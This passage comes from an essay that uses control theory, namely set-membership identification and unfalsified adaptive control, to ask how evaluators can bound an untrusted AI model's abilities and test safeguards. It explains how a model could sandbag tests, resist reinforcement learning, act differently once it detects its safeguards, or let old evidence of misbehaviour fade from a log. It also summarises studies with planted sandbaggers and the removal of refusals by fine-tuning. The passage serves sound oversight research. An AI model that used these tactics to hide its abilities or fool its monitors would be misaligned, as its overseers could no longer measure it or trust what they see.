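They illustrated this with a simplified model of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics. They kept the overall spread of the disturbances the same but raised the hard limit from 1 to 2 and then to 3, which made disturbances near the limit rarer. The feasible sets became larger, although they gave the method the correct limit each time. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) reaches the faster of the two rates for plants in which the input multiplies the plant's internal state, but it also treats the noise limits as known.

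Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, found the same dependence on extreme noise in nonlinear plants such as pendulums and drones. They also show that random inputs are enough to identify such a plant if the functions in its equations are *analytic*, which roughly means that their behaviour in one small region determines their behaviour everywhere. Random inputs can fail when the functions are smooth but not analytic, because such a function can be flat in one region and active in another, and data from the first region may contain no information about the second.

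### The price of a worst-case guarantee

These convergence results rely on noise that is random. Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems*, asked how long an experiment has to be if the noise can take any values within its limit, including the least helpful ones. The output of their plant is a weighted sum of the last N inputs, plus noise:

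yᵢ = h₁uᵢ₋₁ + h₂uᵢ₋₂ + … + h_N uᵢ₋N + eᵢ, with |eᵢ| ≤ ε

The engineer can choose any inputs between −1 and 1 and wants to find the N weights. Dahleh and colleagues measure the distance between two plants by adding up the absolute differences between their weights. The width of the feasible set is the greatest distance between any two plants in it.

No experiment can guarantee a width below 2ε. Two plants can have opposite weights whose absolute values add up to ε in each plant. Neither plant can produce an output larger than ε, so noise within the limit can cancel the output of either one. The instrument then always reads zero for both plants, so the measurements cannot distinguish them, even though they are 2ε apart.

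The theorem gives the length of the shortest experiment that guarantees this best possible width. It is at least 2^(N−1) + N − 1 samples and at most 2^N + N − 1:

| Number of weights, N | Shortest sufficient experiment is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 samples | 10 samples |
| 10 | 521 | 1,033 |
| 20 | 524,307 | 1,048,595 |
| 30 | 536,870,941 | 1,073,741,853 |

Dahleh and colleagues note that 20 or 30 weights are common in practice. At one sample per second, collecting the minimum number of samples would take about six days for 20 weights and 17 years for 30.

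The proof uses another pair of opposite plants, and three weights are enough to show how it works. Let ε be 1, and suppose that three consecutive inputs in the experiment, counting back from the most recent, never have the signs plus, plus, minus, or the opposite signs. Consider a plant with weights ½, ½ and −½. Its output is the sum of three terms, each between −½ and ½. All three could have the same sign only if the inputs had one of the missing patterns, so at most two add together and the output stays between −1 and 1. Noise can therefore cancel it at every moment. The same is true of the opposite plant, with weights −½, −½ and ½, so an engineer who reads only zeros cannot rule out either one. The distance between them is 3, which is more than the best possible width of 2.

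If the experiment had included the inputs −1, 1 and 1 in that order, the first plant would have produced an output of 1.5 and the second −1.5, a difference that noise of at most 1 could not have hidden. To reach the best possible width, the engineer therefore has to include, for each pattern of N signs, either that pattern or its opposite. The 2^N patterns form 2^(N−1) opposite pairs, and each run of N consecutive inputs can cover only one pair, which gives the lower limit in the theorem. The upper limit comes from a sequence of inputs that contains every pattern.

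Dahleh and colleagues show that the length of the experiment needed still grows exponentially with N even if we accept a width K times the minimum. This matters because, with 20 weights, the two hidden plants are only about 5% further apart than the minimum, so they are an obstacle only if we insist on nearly the best possible width. To show that the problem remains at larger widths, they choose the sign of each weight by coin toss. For K = 2 and 100 weights, the plant's output can reach the noise limit only if at least 75 of the 100 terms have the same sign, and the chance of that at any one moment is below one in 200,000. Unless the experiment is very long, some plant of this kind will stay hidden throughout.

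For K = 2, their formula requires at least about 240,000 samples for 100 weights and about 115 billion for 200. The compromise may still help with small problems, since the formula requires only six samples for 20 weights. Dahleh and colleagues credit Poolla and Tikku's *On the Time-Complexity of Worst-Case System-Identification* (1994) with slightly earlier and somewhat weaker results of the same kind.

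Two later results limit how widely the theorem applies. *Complexity of identification of linear systems with rational transfer functions* (1998) found that, for the class of plants it considers, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters if the engineer measures error by adding up absolute errors, as Dahleh and colleagues do, but only in proportion to that number for squared errors. However, the sum of absolute errors is the relevant measure when an opponent might choose the future inputs, because it gives the largest mistake that the engineer's equation could make about the plant's output for any sequence of inputs between −1 and 1.

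For the other result, Tikku and Ljung (1995) compared several assumptions about noise in *Worst-case identification in l1 for f.i.r linear systems*. They found that the amount of data needed can be "quite reasonable" if the distribution of the noise's energy meets mild constraints. This is plausible because the proof by Dahleh and colleagues requires the noise to mirror the plant's output at every moment of the experiment. Ordinary electrical noise is unlikely to do that, but an opponent who can see the input and choose the error has a reason to.

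### What newer methods assume

Much real noise has no hard limit, since a bell curve allows errors of any size. In *Beyond Bounded Noise*, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) replace the limit on each error with a limit on the average squared size of all the errors. Their method gives a set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They assume that the errors are independent, average zero and rarely take very large values, that the inputs are varied enough, and that the engineer knows the noise's typical size.

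They also found that if the engineer assumes too small a typical size, the set eventually becomes empty, while too large a size may keep the set from ever closing in on the truth. In one simulation, where the noise was 10% larger than assumed, their set became empty, which exposed the mistake. An older method gave no warning, and its sets contained the true plant 93% of the time instead of the promised 95%. However, the newer method is slower. At its guaranteed rate, halving the width of the set can take sixteen times as much data.

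The warning depends on the noise being random. Brändle and colleagues explain that an adversary could make the noise proportional to the plant's state and input. For example, if θ is 2 and the noise is always 0.2u, the data are identical to those from a plant with θ = 2.2 and no noise, so more data cannot distinguish the two.

Another way to reduce the amount of data needed is to choose better experiments. In *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026) look for input sequences that guarantee the required accuracy for every plant compatible with what the engineer already knows. In one example, a network of 1,000 identical units with 3,000 internal variables and 2,000 inputs, their method needs 11 samples, while a standard method that doesn't use the engineer's prior knowledge needs at least 6,005,000.

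Nearly all of this saving comes from prior knowledge. The engineer knows that the units are identical and don't affect one another, so only five numbers are unknown. The engineer also knows that these numbers are small. The engineer must know the noise limit too, and be able to make the inputs large enough to stand out from the noise. If the units differed slightly, the guarantee from the 11 samples would no longer apply.

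Shakouri and colleagues also ask when an experiment can identify a plant exactly despite noise. They prove that no input can guarantee this for every candidate unless the candidates are some minimum distance apart. In one example, two unknown parameters must be whole numbers from −5 to 5, which leaves 121 possible plants. With noise of at most 0.01, the three inputs 44, 4 and 0 are enough to identify the right one. If the parameters could take any value in that range, no experiment could guarantee an exact answer, because noise can always hide a small enough difference.

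### Test scores and the missing extremes

Applying these methods to an untrusted AI model is again an inference by analogy, with the assumed limit on the elicitation gap in place of the error bound. Evaluators could try to estimate that limit the way Lauricella and Fagiano estimate a noise limit. They would start by assuming no gap, find that no single level of ability fits all the scores, and increase the assumed gap until one does.

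The model in the earlier example has a real ability of 80 and scored 50 and 74 on two tests. If scores never overstate ability, the smallest gap consistent with both scores is 24 points, so any smaller assumed gap was wrong. But the real gap on the first test was 30, so the estimate is 6 points too low. With scores of 50 and 52, the estimated gap would be only 2 points.

In general, this estimate is the difference between the model's best and worst scores, while the largest real gap is the difference between its ability and its worst score. The estimate is therefore too low by the difference between the model's ability and its best score. It is correct only if the model performed at its full ability on at least one test. This condition is the AI counterpart of the requirement that the noise explore its bound, and a model that holds back on every test violates it. More tests wouldn't expose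 a model that always performs at three-quarters of its ability, just as more data wouldn't expose noise that is always proportional to the input.

Better test design addresses only part of the problem, because it doesn't make the model do its best on any particular test. Evaluators can vary the tasks, as engineers vary their inputs, and choose those most likely to separate strong models from weak ones. They can also save effort by assuming that one underlying skill determines performance on many tasks, much as Shakouri and colleagues assume that all the units in a network are identical, but the bound then depends on that assumption.

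The sample counts of Dahleh and colleagues don't transfer to an AI model, because it is not a weighted sum of its last N inputs. But a similar difficulty could arise if a model behaved differently only for one particular combination of 20 yes-or-no features of its situation. Evaluators who knew nothing else about the trigger might have to try about a million combinations to find it. Tikku and Ljung's milder assumptions reduced the number of samples engineers needed to a manageable level, but evaluators can't simply adopt those assumptions for a model that may be choosing its own errors.

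Evaluators can therefore treat an estimated gap as a minimum. A higher score on a later test can show that the allowance was too small, but scores alone cannot show that it is large enough. For that, evaluators also need a reason to believe that the scores include the model's best performance, such as knowledge of how they trained or rewarded the model during the test.

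## Can safeguards be tested against data without any bound?

Set-membership methods need an error bound to narrow down the plant from data. Unfalsified control, Safonov's alternative to prior bounds, tries to avoid that need by working without a model of the plant. The engineer keeps a list of candidate controllers and removes each one that, according to the recorded data, would have missed the specification. The method can reject a controller before anyone connects it. *The unfalsified control concept and learning* (Safonov and Tsao, 1997) develops the theory "without a plant model or other prejudicial assumptions". On his page of *Publications, Reports and Other Links*, Safonov advises engineers to use criteria that they can compute directly from sensor readings and control signals, and to avoid "noise models" and other prior beliefs.

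If the same approach worked for AI, evaluators could test safeguards on records of a model's behaviour without first settling how capable the model is.

### Striking controllers off a list

Jun and Safonov (2002) restate the definition in *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method*. Measurements *falsify* a controller when they are enough to deduce that it would violate the specification if it were in the loop. Otherwise the controller is unfalsified, which means only that nothing measured so far contradicts it.

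To judge a controller from data that another controller produced, the method works backwards from the record. Suppose a cruise control sets the throttle, in per cent, to a gain K times the difference between the chosen speed and the actual speed. On one stretch of road, the record shows a steady 50 km/h with the throttle at 10%. A controller with a gain of 2 would have produced that throttle setting if the driver had chosen 55 km/h, because 2 × (55 − 50) = 10. With a gain of 0.5, the driver would have had to choose 70 km/h.

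These hypothetical choices are *fictitious reference signals*. The fictitious reference for a controller is the command that would have led to exactly the recorded data if that controller had been in the loop all along. If u is the control signal, y is the output and the controller follows u = K(r − y), where r is the command, then the fictitious reference is

r̃ = y + u/K

Suppose the specification requires the car to stay within 10 km/h of the chosen speed. With a gain of 0.5, the driver would have asked for 70 km/h and got 50, so the record falsifies that gain, even if nobody has ever installed it. With a gain of 2, the shortfall would have been only 5 km/h, so that controller remains a candidate.

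The calculation contains no equation for the car, but it assumes that a given throttle setting would have produced the same speed whichever controller had set it. For a car this is obvious, because the engine responds to the throttle and not to the formula used to set it.

The general theorem uses three sets, each containing combinations of a command, an output and a control signal (r, y, u). D contains the combinations consistent with the measurements, C contains those that the controller's equations permit, and S contains those that meet the specification. The controller is unfalsified if and only if

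for every (r₀, y₀, u₀) in D ∩ C, there is at least one pair (u₁, y₁) such that (r₀, y₁, u₁) is in D ∩ C ∩ S.

In words, for every command that the record and the controller together allow, it must still be possible that the specification was met. The phrase "at least one" matters when the record is incomplete, because a controller stays on the list as long as one possibility consistent with the record would be acceptable. If the record fixes u and y completely, and each controller has only one fictitious reference, the test is the one in the cruise control example, where the engineer computes r̃ and checks whether r̃, y and u together meet the specification.

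### From a list to a guarantee

A pass or fail against a fixed specification doesn't tell an engineer which surviving controller to use, so later versions give each controller a cost. A common choice is

V(K, t) = the largest value, over all times τ up to t, of (‖u‖² + ‖r̃ − y‖²) / (‖r̃‖² + α)

Here ‖x‖² is the total of x² from the start of the record to time τ, and α is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator adds up the control effort and the error, and the denominator measures the command that would have produced them, so the cost is high if a small command would have produced large signals. Because the cost is the largest value of this ratio so far, it never decreases.

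A supervisor program recomputes every controller's cost as data arrive. When the connected controller's cost exceeds the lowest cost on the list by more than a margin ε, the program switches to the lowest-cost controller. It may also enforce a *dwell time*, a minimum interval between switches.

This switching must eventually stop if some controller on the list has a cost that can never exceed a number M. The program chooses a controller when its cost is the lowest, and abandons it only when its cost is more than ε above the lowest. Since costs never fall, a controller's cost must rise by more than ε between when the program chooses it and when the program abandons it. The program can therefore abandon each controller only about M/ε times before that controller's cost passes M, after which the program never chooses it again.

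The final controller's cost then stays bounded, but the engineer still needs to know that a bounded cost means a stable system. Wang, Paul and colleagues (2005) call this property *cost detectability* in *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*. A cost and a list of controllers have it if, for any plant and any finite number of switches, the final controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the data show no instability. They prove that suitable costs have this property if a stable calculation can recover each controller's fictitious reference from past data. They also prove that this condition is necessary for linear controllers with fixed settings.

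The condition excludes some ordinary controllers. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, explain that if the calculation is unstable, the slightest noise makes r̃ grow without limit, whatever the data. The top and bottom of the fraction then grow together, so its value approaches 1, which looks harmless. Dehghani et al. avoid the problem by restructuring the controllers.

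The other condition is *feasibility*, which means that at least one controller on the list can stabilise the plant. Wang and colleagues call it the weakest assumption about the plant under which anyone can guarantee stabilisation. Mårtensson showed in the 1980s that feasibility is enough if a program tries the controllers in a fixed order, but this could take a very long time. Unfalsified control is faster because data from one controller can count against the others.

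The system is stable for every possible command if feasibility and cost detectability hold. Wang and Safonov (2005), in *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers*, call a control method "safe" if it always stabilises the plant when some controller on its list could. That definition does not cover what happens before the method settles.

### A good controller replaced by a bad one

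Dehghani and colleagues tested the method on one of the simplest unstable plants, written 1/(s − 1) in control notation. This is shorthand for the equation

dy/dt = y + u

With no control signal, the output grows in proportion to itself, as e^t. Their list contains two controllers of the form u = K(r − y), with gains of 2 and 0.5. Substituting the controller into the plant equation gives

dy/dt = (1 − K)y + Kr

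The *closed-loop pole*, 1 − K, determines whether a disturbance dies out or grows. With a gain of 2 the pole is −1, so disturbances shrink as e^(−t). With a gain of 0.5 the pole is +0.5, so they grow as e^(0.5t) and double about every 1.4 seconds. The list is feasible and satisfies the condition for cost detectability.

Dehghani and colleagues connected the good gain first, used the command r = sin t, and allowed a switch every five seconds. The program switched from the good gain to the bad one at the first opportunity.

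The reason is that the good gain, which keeps the plant under control, has the higher cost. Once the good loop has settled, the command and the error each have an amplitude of 1, and the control signal has an amplitude of 2. Ignoring the small constant α, the fraction for the good gain is (2² + 1²)/1² = 5. For the bad gain, the fictitious reference is y + 2u, which has an amplitude of √10, and the fictitious error is 2u, which has an amplitude of 4, so the fraction is (2² + 4²)/10 = 2. Start-up effects raise the bad gain's recorded maximum to a little under 3, still well below 5.

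With the bad gain connected, the signals grew and the bad gain's cost overtook the good gain's. After five seconds the program switched back to the good gain and stayed with it. Shorter dwell times increased the number of switches, from two with a dwell time of five seconds to four with one second, six with 0.1 seconds and ten with 0.001 seconds. The total time with the bad gain rose to 7 seconds with a dwell time of one second and fell to 2.5 seconds with 0.1 seconds, so shorter dwell times did not reliably reduce it.

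The results were much worse when the plant did not start at rest. The dwell time in these runs was five seconds:

| Initial state | Time with the bad gain connected | Largest control signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 seconds | 4.05 |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 54.65 |
| 5 | 15 seconds | 645.3 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 7,483 |
| 50 | 25 seconds | 55,000 |
| 100 | 30 seconds | 119,400 |
| 120 | 35 seconds | 1,228,000 |

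The command never exceeded 1 in these runs. A large initial state has this effect because the fictitious reference is calculated as if the plant had started at rest. At first, the output and control signal are large while the command is still close to zero, so the good gain's cost becomes very high, and it can never come down. For the bad gain, the same signals imply a large fictitious command, so its cost stays low. Once the bad gain is connected, the program won't switch back until the bad gain's cost exceeds the good gain's inflated cost.

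For a fixed dwell time and a limited range of initial states, there is a limit to how long this can last. But the limit grows with the range, and Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single figure covers every case. This does not contradict the stability theorem, because the program settled on the good gain every time and the theorem does not guarantee that the signals stay small until then.

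### Why the record can hide a bad controller

They also proved a more general result, that the cost of a destabilising controller may stay bounded for as long as it is disconnected. While a good controller is connected, the output and the control signal are at most some fixed multiple of the command. The fictitious reference for the bad controller is a stable calculation from those two signals, so the whole numerator of its cost is also at most some multiple k of ‖r‖². The denominator is never less than α. Hence

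V(bad controller, t) ≤ k‖r‖²/α

If the command eventually dies away, ‖r‖² is finite and the bad controller's cost can never exceed this limit. A sine wave never dies away, so its ‖r‖² grows without bound and the formula sets no limit on the cost. Dehghani and colleagues handle that case separately by showing that the fictitious reference grows in step with the command. This is why the bad gain's fraction settles at 2 in the two-gain example.

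The record could falsify the gain of 0.5 only if it contained the kind of growth that this gain causes. When this gain is connected and the command is zero, u = −0.5y, so its fictitious reference is y + 2u = 0. The output still grows, and the cost grows without limit. A working controller prevents that growth, so it keeps the evidence out of the record.

Dehghani, Anderson and Kennedy (2008), in *Practical Novel Tests for Ensuring Safe Adaptive Control*, use "safe" more strictly than Wang and Safonov, to mean that a destabilising controller never enters the loop, even temporarily. They show how to achieve this if the plant is linear, its behaviour doesn't change over time, and a controller known to work is already connected. The engineer applies a constant command and computes a signal closely related to the new controller's fictitious reference. If the signal settles at zero or below, the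 new controller cannot be stable.

This test catches the bad gain in the earlier example. With the gain of 2 connected and a constant command of 1, the output settles at 2 and the control signal at −2. The fictitious reference for the gain of 0.5 is then 2 + 2 × (−2) = −2, so the engineer can reject that gain without connecting it. A negative value means that the new loop would have an odd number of growing patterns, and therefore at least one. A positive value does not prove stability, because there could be two growing patterns. To determine whether the loop would be stable, Dehghani, Anderson and Kennedy add a second test that measures the response over a limited range of frequencies.

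An engineer could therefore have found evidence against the bad gain in data from the working loop, but only if they knew that the plant was linear and unchanging. The cost function doesn't use that knowledge, so the loop becomes unstable for a period.

### The defenders' reply

Jin, Siahaan and colleagues, including Safonov, responded in *Improving the Transient Performance of Unfalsified Adaptive Control with Modified Hysteresis Algorithms* (2014). They accept that the problem is real but point out that convergence is still guaranteed, and they blame a switching margin (ε) that is too small. When they reran the two-gain example starting with the bad gain, the signals reached the thousands with ε = 0.1 but stayed in the tens with ε = 1. A smaller margin allows more switches, and every return to a destabilising controller lets the signals grow again. It had seemed the cautious choice because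 it keeps the final controller's cost close to the best available.

They also tried making the program ignore differences in cost below a threshold. With a threshold of 4, the signals reached the hundreds. With a threshold of 6, the program switched once, from the bad gain to the good one, and the signals stayed in the tens. A threshold of 150 left the bad gain connected for longer before the single switch, but it still did better than a threshold of 4.

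Their theorem explains the difference between the thresholds of 4 and 6. A list of N controllers needs at most N − 1 switches if the threshold is at least as high as the worst cost of the best controller on the list. From a state of rest, the good gain's cost approaches but never exceeds 5, so a threshold of 6 is high enough and 4 is not. But calculating that bound requires the plant's equation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold this way takes "some knowledge", and for engineers without it they suggest a margin proportional to the cost. Their reruns also left out the large initial states that produced the worst figures.

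Jin and Safonov (2012), in *Unfalsified adaptive control*, introduced switching rules that connect destabilising controllers less often and allow the cost to give less weight to old data. Giving old data less weight is useful if the plant changes, since a controller that failed last year may work now. *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants* (Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues, 2013) proved stability for a changing plant, provided that the plant changes rarely or slowly and that, at every moment, some controller on the list would stabilise the plant as it then is.

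Engineers are still working on how quickly a program can detect a bad controller. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) presents a method that keeps each controller connected long enough to detect instability and gather evidence about the plant. The method calculates a minimum for that interval, which earlier work had described only qualitatively. The number of steps it needs to find the right controller among N grows as N log² N, compared with N² for its predecessor. But it still has to connect some of the wrong controllers to gather evidence about them.

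### Feasibility is a bound

The critics also object that the method may rely on knowledge of the plant that it claims not to assume. Dehghani and colleagues remark that postulating at least one stabilising controller on the list "would make sense if the designer knew something about the plant". Anderson and Dehghani (2008), in *Challenges of adaptive control*, make the same point about adaptive control in general. If the plant is unknown, the objective may be unachievable in practice, and a control method has to allow for that.

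In the two-gain example, assuming that at least one controller on the list works is the same as assuming a bound on the plant. Suppose the plant is dy/dt = ay + u, with a unknown. The closed-loop pole is a − K, so a gain of 2 works only if a is below 2, and a gain of 0.5 works only if a is below 0.5. "At least one controller on this list works" is therefore equivalent to "a is less than 2", which is a familiar kind of bound in robust control.

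If a is 3, the poles are +1 and +2.5, so the system is unstable with either gain, and switching between them doesn't help. In theory, adding a gain of 100 to the list would extend the bound to 100. But real equipment has delays and limits on its control signals, so an engineer can't cover every possibility by adding larger gains.

Jun and Safonov concede that engineers have no systematic way to choose the initial list of controllers. A longer list is more likely to contain one that works, but it takes more computing to check. Nobody can verify in advance that the data won't eliminate every controller on the list, because the data don't exist yet. If none survives, the engineer learns that the list or the specification is inadequate but not which, much as an empty feasible set shows that an assumption is false without identifying it.

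The designer also has to choose the specification, because the data can't determine it. Jun and Safonov ran a version of the method that adjusts a single gain continuously. With the same plant and starting gain of 0.1, the gain went to about 177 when the specification limited the accumulated error, and to 2.77 when it limited the error at each moment.

Feasibility may still be easier to justify than a detailed plant model. An engineer who has controlled twenty similar machines, each with one of the same five settings, has good reason to expect that one of the five will work on the twenty-first, even without an equation for any of the machines. The method works best in that situation.

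### Replaying a model's behaviour

Unfalsified control doesn't appear in any published control evaluation of an AI model either, so applying it here is an inference by analogy. The candidate controllers would be safeguard designs, and the data would be a log of what the model did under the safeguards then in place. Evaluators would work out what each design would have done with the same log and reject those that would have failed to meet the specification.

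Suppose a log contains 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful ones that a red team planted, so the evaluators know which they are. The specification requires a design to stop at least 19 of the 20 and hold up no more than 2% of the harmless actions. One design would have stopped only 12 harmful actions, so the log falsifies it. A second would have stopped all 20 but held up 900 harmless actions, or about 9%, so it fails too. A third would have stopped all 20 and held up 150 harmless actions, or 1.5%, so it survives. The evaluators can run this test without a bound on the model's abilities.

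Replay is exact for a car because the car responds only to the throttle. An AI model responds to everything it receives, and safeguards change what it receives. If a new design had blocked the model's fortieth action, the model would have received a refusal, and the rest of the log might have been different. This is true even of a model with no harmful aims. Control engineers solve this problem with the fictitious reference, a different command for which the same record would have occurred. Evaluators have no comparable way to find a different task that would have made the model behave exactly as logged under the new safeguards. Strictly, a log is evidence about a new design only up to the first point where that design would have changed what the model received.

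Replay can also mislead when the model is untrusted, because the model may behave differently if it detects which safeguards are in place. Suppose we change the two-gain example so that the plant is dy/dt = ay + u, with a = 1 when the connected gain is 2 but a = 3 when it is 2.5. An engineer who records the plant under the gain of 2 would predict that a gain of 2.5 puts the pole at 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is more stable than before. When the engineer connects the new gain, the pole is actually 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 and the signals grow. A longer record would not have helped, since all of it would describe a plant with a = 1.

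A bound is more reliable than replay under this change. If the engineer knows that a never exceeds 3, whichever controller is connected, a gain of 4 keeps the pole at −1 or below, however the plant reacts.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) assumes an "oblivious adversary", meaning that the disturbances and costs are fixed before the first control input and do not depend on the program's random choices. A plant that reacts to the program violates this assumption. The paper also assumes that the plant's equations are known, so the engineer can leave destabilising controllers off the list from the start. *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (2023) allows for an unknown plant and for controllers that may destabilise it. Neither setup describes a model that detects its safeguards and acts accordingly, and AI models can sometimes tell that they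 are being tested.

A model that behaves well under strict safeguards therefore creates the same problem as the good gain. Its log contains no harmful actions, so no design on the list can fail for missing one, and even a design with no checks passes. That design also holds up no harmless work, so a program that picked the passing design that held up the least harmless work would choose it. Planting harmful actions in the log, as in the example, prevents this, but then the test covers only the actions the red team thought of.

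Evaluators could restore the replay assumption by ensuring that the model can't tell the designs apart. For instance, two designs might differ only in how many finished logs a person reads, and no information about the reading would reach the model. A log collected under one design would then be good evidence about the other. But this assumes a bound on the model's knowledge of its safeguards, and the evaluators would have to justify that bound like any other.

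Cost detectability, the stability theorem's requirement that instability show up in the measured cost, is also doubtful for an AI model. In a control loop, instability eventually does show up, because the sensors measure the signals that grow. Harm from an untrusted model may not appear in the log, or a reviewer may not recognise it, so the measured cost of a failed design can stay low indefinitely. Giving less weight to old data suits a plant that has really changed, but it would also let a model erase the evidence of past misbehaviour by behaving well for long enough.

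### What replay can still do

Even so, evaluators can use replay to reject bad designs with little effort. Once they have a log, they can check hundreds of designs against it by computer, without exposing anyone to a weak one.

Rejection also remains valid for a model that reacts to its safeguards, as long as the evaluation assumes the worst about the model's intentions. If a logged sequence of harmful actions would have passed through a new design without being stopped or changing anything the model received, the model could have taken the same actions under that design. It might have done something else, but one successful strategy is enough for the design to fail. The model's freedom to react can only add ways for a design to fail, so a rejected design would still be rejected, though one that survived the test may be worse than it looked.

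The rejection depends on two facts that evaluators can check: the actions were really harmful, and they would still be possible under the new design. If the design would have removed the model's access to a file before the harmful action, the log doesn't show that the action would have succeeded. Rejecting a design for holding up too much harmless work is less reliable, because a model might work differently if it were interrupted more often, but it is still a reasonable way to shorten a list of designs.

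When a safeguard design passes a test on recorded data, it has been tested only against behaviour that occurred under other safeguards. Before relying on it, evaluators need a red team that knows the design and tries to defeat it, and they still have to decide how capable a model the red team should imitate.

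## What do tests show about a model's limits if it may be holding back?

To decide how capable a model the red team should imitate, evaluators usually begin by testing the real one. If it doesn't complete a task, they may conclude that it can't and set a capability bound on that basis. But the model may instead have lacked a tool or enough time, refused the request, or deliberately underperformed, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*.

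### How large a gap the conclusion can survive

As before, if g is the largest elicitation gap that the evaluators allow for, a model that scores s has an ability a in this range:

s ≤ a ≤ s + g

Suppose a developer regards an ability of 50 points or more as dangerous, and the model scores 40. If the evaluators allow for a gap of up to 15 points between the model's score and its ability, its ability could be as high as 55, so they can't rule out a dangerous ability. To rule it out, they would need either a score below 35 or a good reason to allow for a gap of less than 10 points.

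A score of 52 would show that the model is over the threshold, whatever the value of g. If the score is 40 and evaluators can't agree on g, they can still report that the score is 10 points below the threshold and let others judge whether the model could be that much better than its score suggests.

### Two arguments that a model is unable

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes how a company could argue that a model it uses internally won't manipulate employees into weakening its safeguards. One option is an *inability argument*, which claims that the model could not do this even if it were motivated to and nothing stood in its way. The paper describes a direct and an indirect form of this argument.

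For the direct form, evaluators have the model try to manipulate people in realistic scenarios and count its successes. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a passing result, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If the attempts are independent and none succeeds, this takes 4,603 attempts per task, because a model with a 0.1% success rate would have just under a 1% chance of failing them all. Realistic tests also need human participants, so the evidence would be expensive.

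The 99% confidence accounts only for chance, since a model that never really tried would also fail 4,603 times. The direct argument therefore also depends on the model having done its best, in conditions close enough to the real ones. Both are hard to establish. Developers train their models not to manipulate people, so evaluators have to undo or get around this training before they can measure how well a model can do it. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people to disable oversight or obtain sensitive data.

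For the indirect form, evaluators test abilities that manipulation is supposed to require. Dassanayake and colleagues list three: a model's awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. If manipulation requires all three, a model that lacks any one can't manipulate people.

The indirect argument holds only if this list covers every way a model could manipulate someone. Dassanayake and colleagues consider it the weaker argument for this reason and recommend direct evidence where possible. They point out that a model that understands people well but plans badly might still succeed in a short conversation. They therefore want cautious thresholds, with a buffer for improvements from better tools or further training after release, but don't say how large it should be.

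The indirect argument doesn't avoid the elicitation gap either, because each of the three scores has its own gap. One possible advantage is that a planning puzzle looks less like a safety test, so a model may have less reason to underperform on it. Dassanayake and colleagues note that deceiving evaluators about an ability is a form of manipulation, so a model that successfully fakes failure on a manipulation test has used some of the ability it appeared to lack.

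### Training a model to do its worst

The simplest way to reduce the gap is to give the model better conditions, such as clearer instructions, more computing time or several attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one if a real attacker could keep trying.

OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an *open-weight* model that anyone would be able to download and train further. A test of the release version would have missed what an attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained the larger version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might.

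They also had to assume a limit on the attacker. Their attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities.

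The effect was large in biology. On one test of long-form questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, and repeating the test would have produced only more zeros. After training, the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to new ability, so the final score may overstate what the model could do before training. When setting an upper limit on an untrusted model's abilities, an overestimate errs on the safe side.

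The trained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework treats a model as significantly increasing an existing risk of severe harm. The comparison with o3 contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

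In cybersecurity, the improvement from training on 264 practice hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and without hints the model solved none of the exercises that required working through a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues then tried other methods, including training on successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. Most of the failures were general, such as wasting time or giving up too early, and training on hacking did not fix them.

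When several methods stop producing gains, evaluators have some reason to think the remaining gap is small, but less reason if the methods share a limitation. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have fallen short of the model's maximum. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They don't estimate how many points fixing any of these might add, so the study provides a much better measured score (s) but no estimate of the remaining gap (g).

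They also had no reason to expect gpt-oss to resist the training, but evaluators can't assume that an untrusted model won't resist. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models prepared to resist reinforcement learning could stop it from drawing out an ability, although training on worked examples quickly recovered the ability. A model that doesn't improve under reinforcement learning may therefore still have the ability.

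### An audit with known answers

To test whether a method closes the gap between a model's score and its ability, researchers need a model whose gap they know. They can make one by training a model to score below its ability unless its input contains a certain signal. The model's score with the signal shows what it can do, and the gap is the difference between that score and its score without the signal.

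Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models in a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, each with a planted gap of at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three were benign, but the red team had made them confusing. Two had odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, and the third was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

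The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them on up to sixteen correct examples per test. Its overall confidence that each model was sandbagging changed as follows:

| Model | What it really was | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
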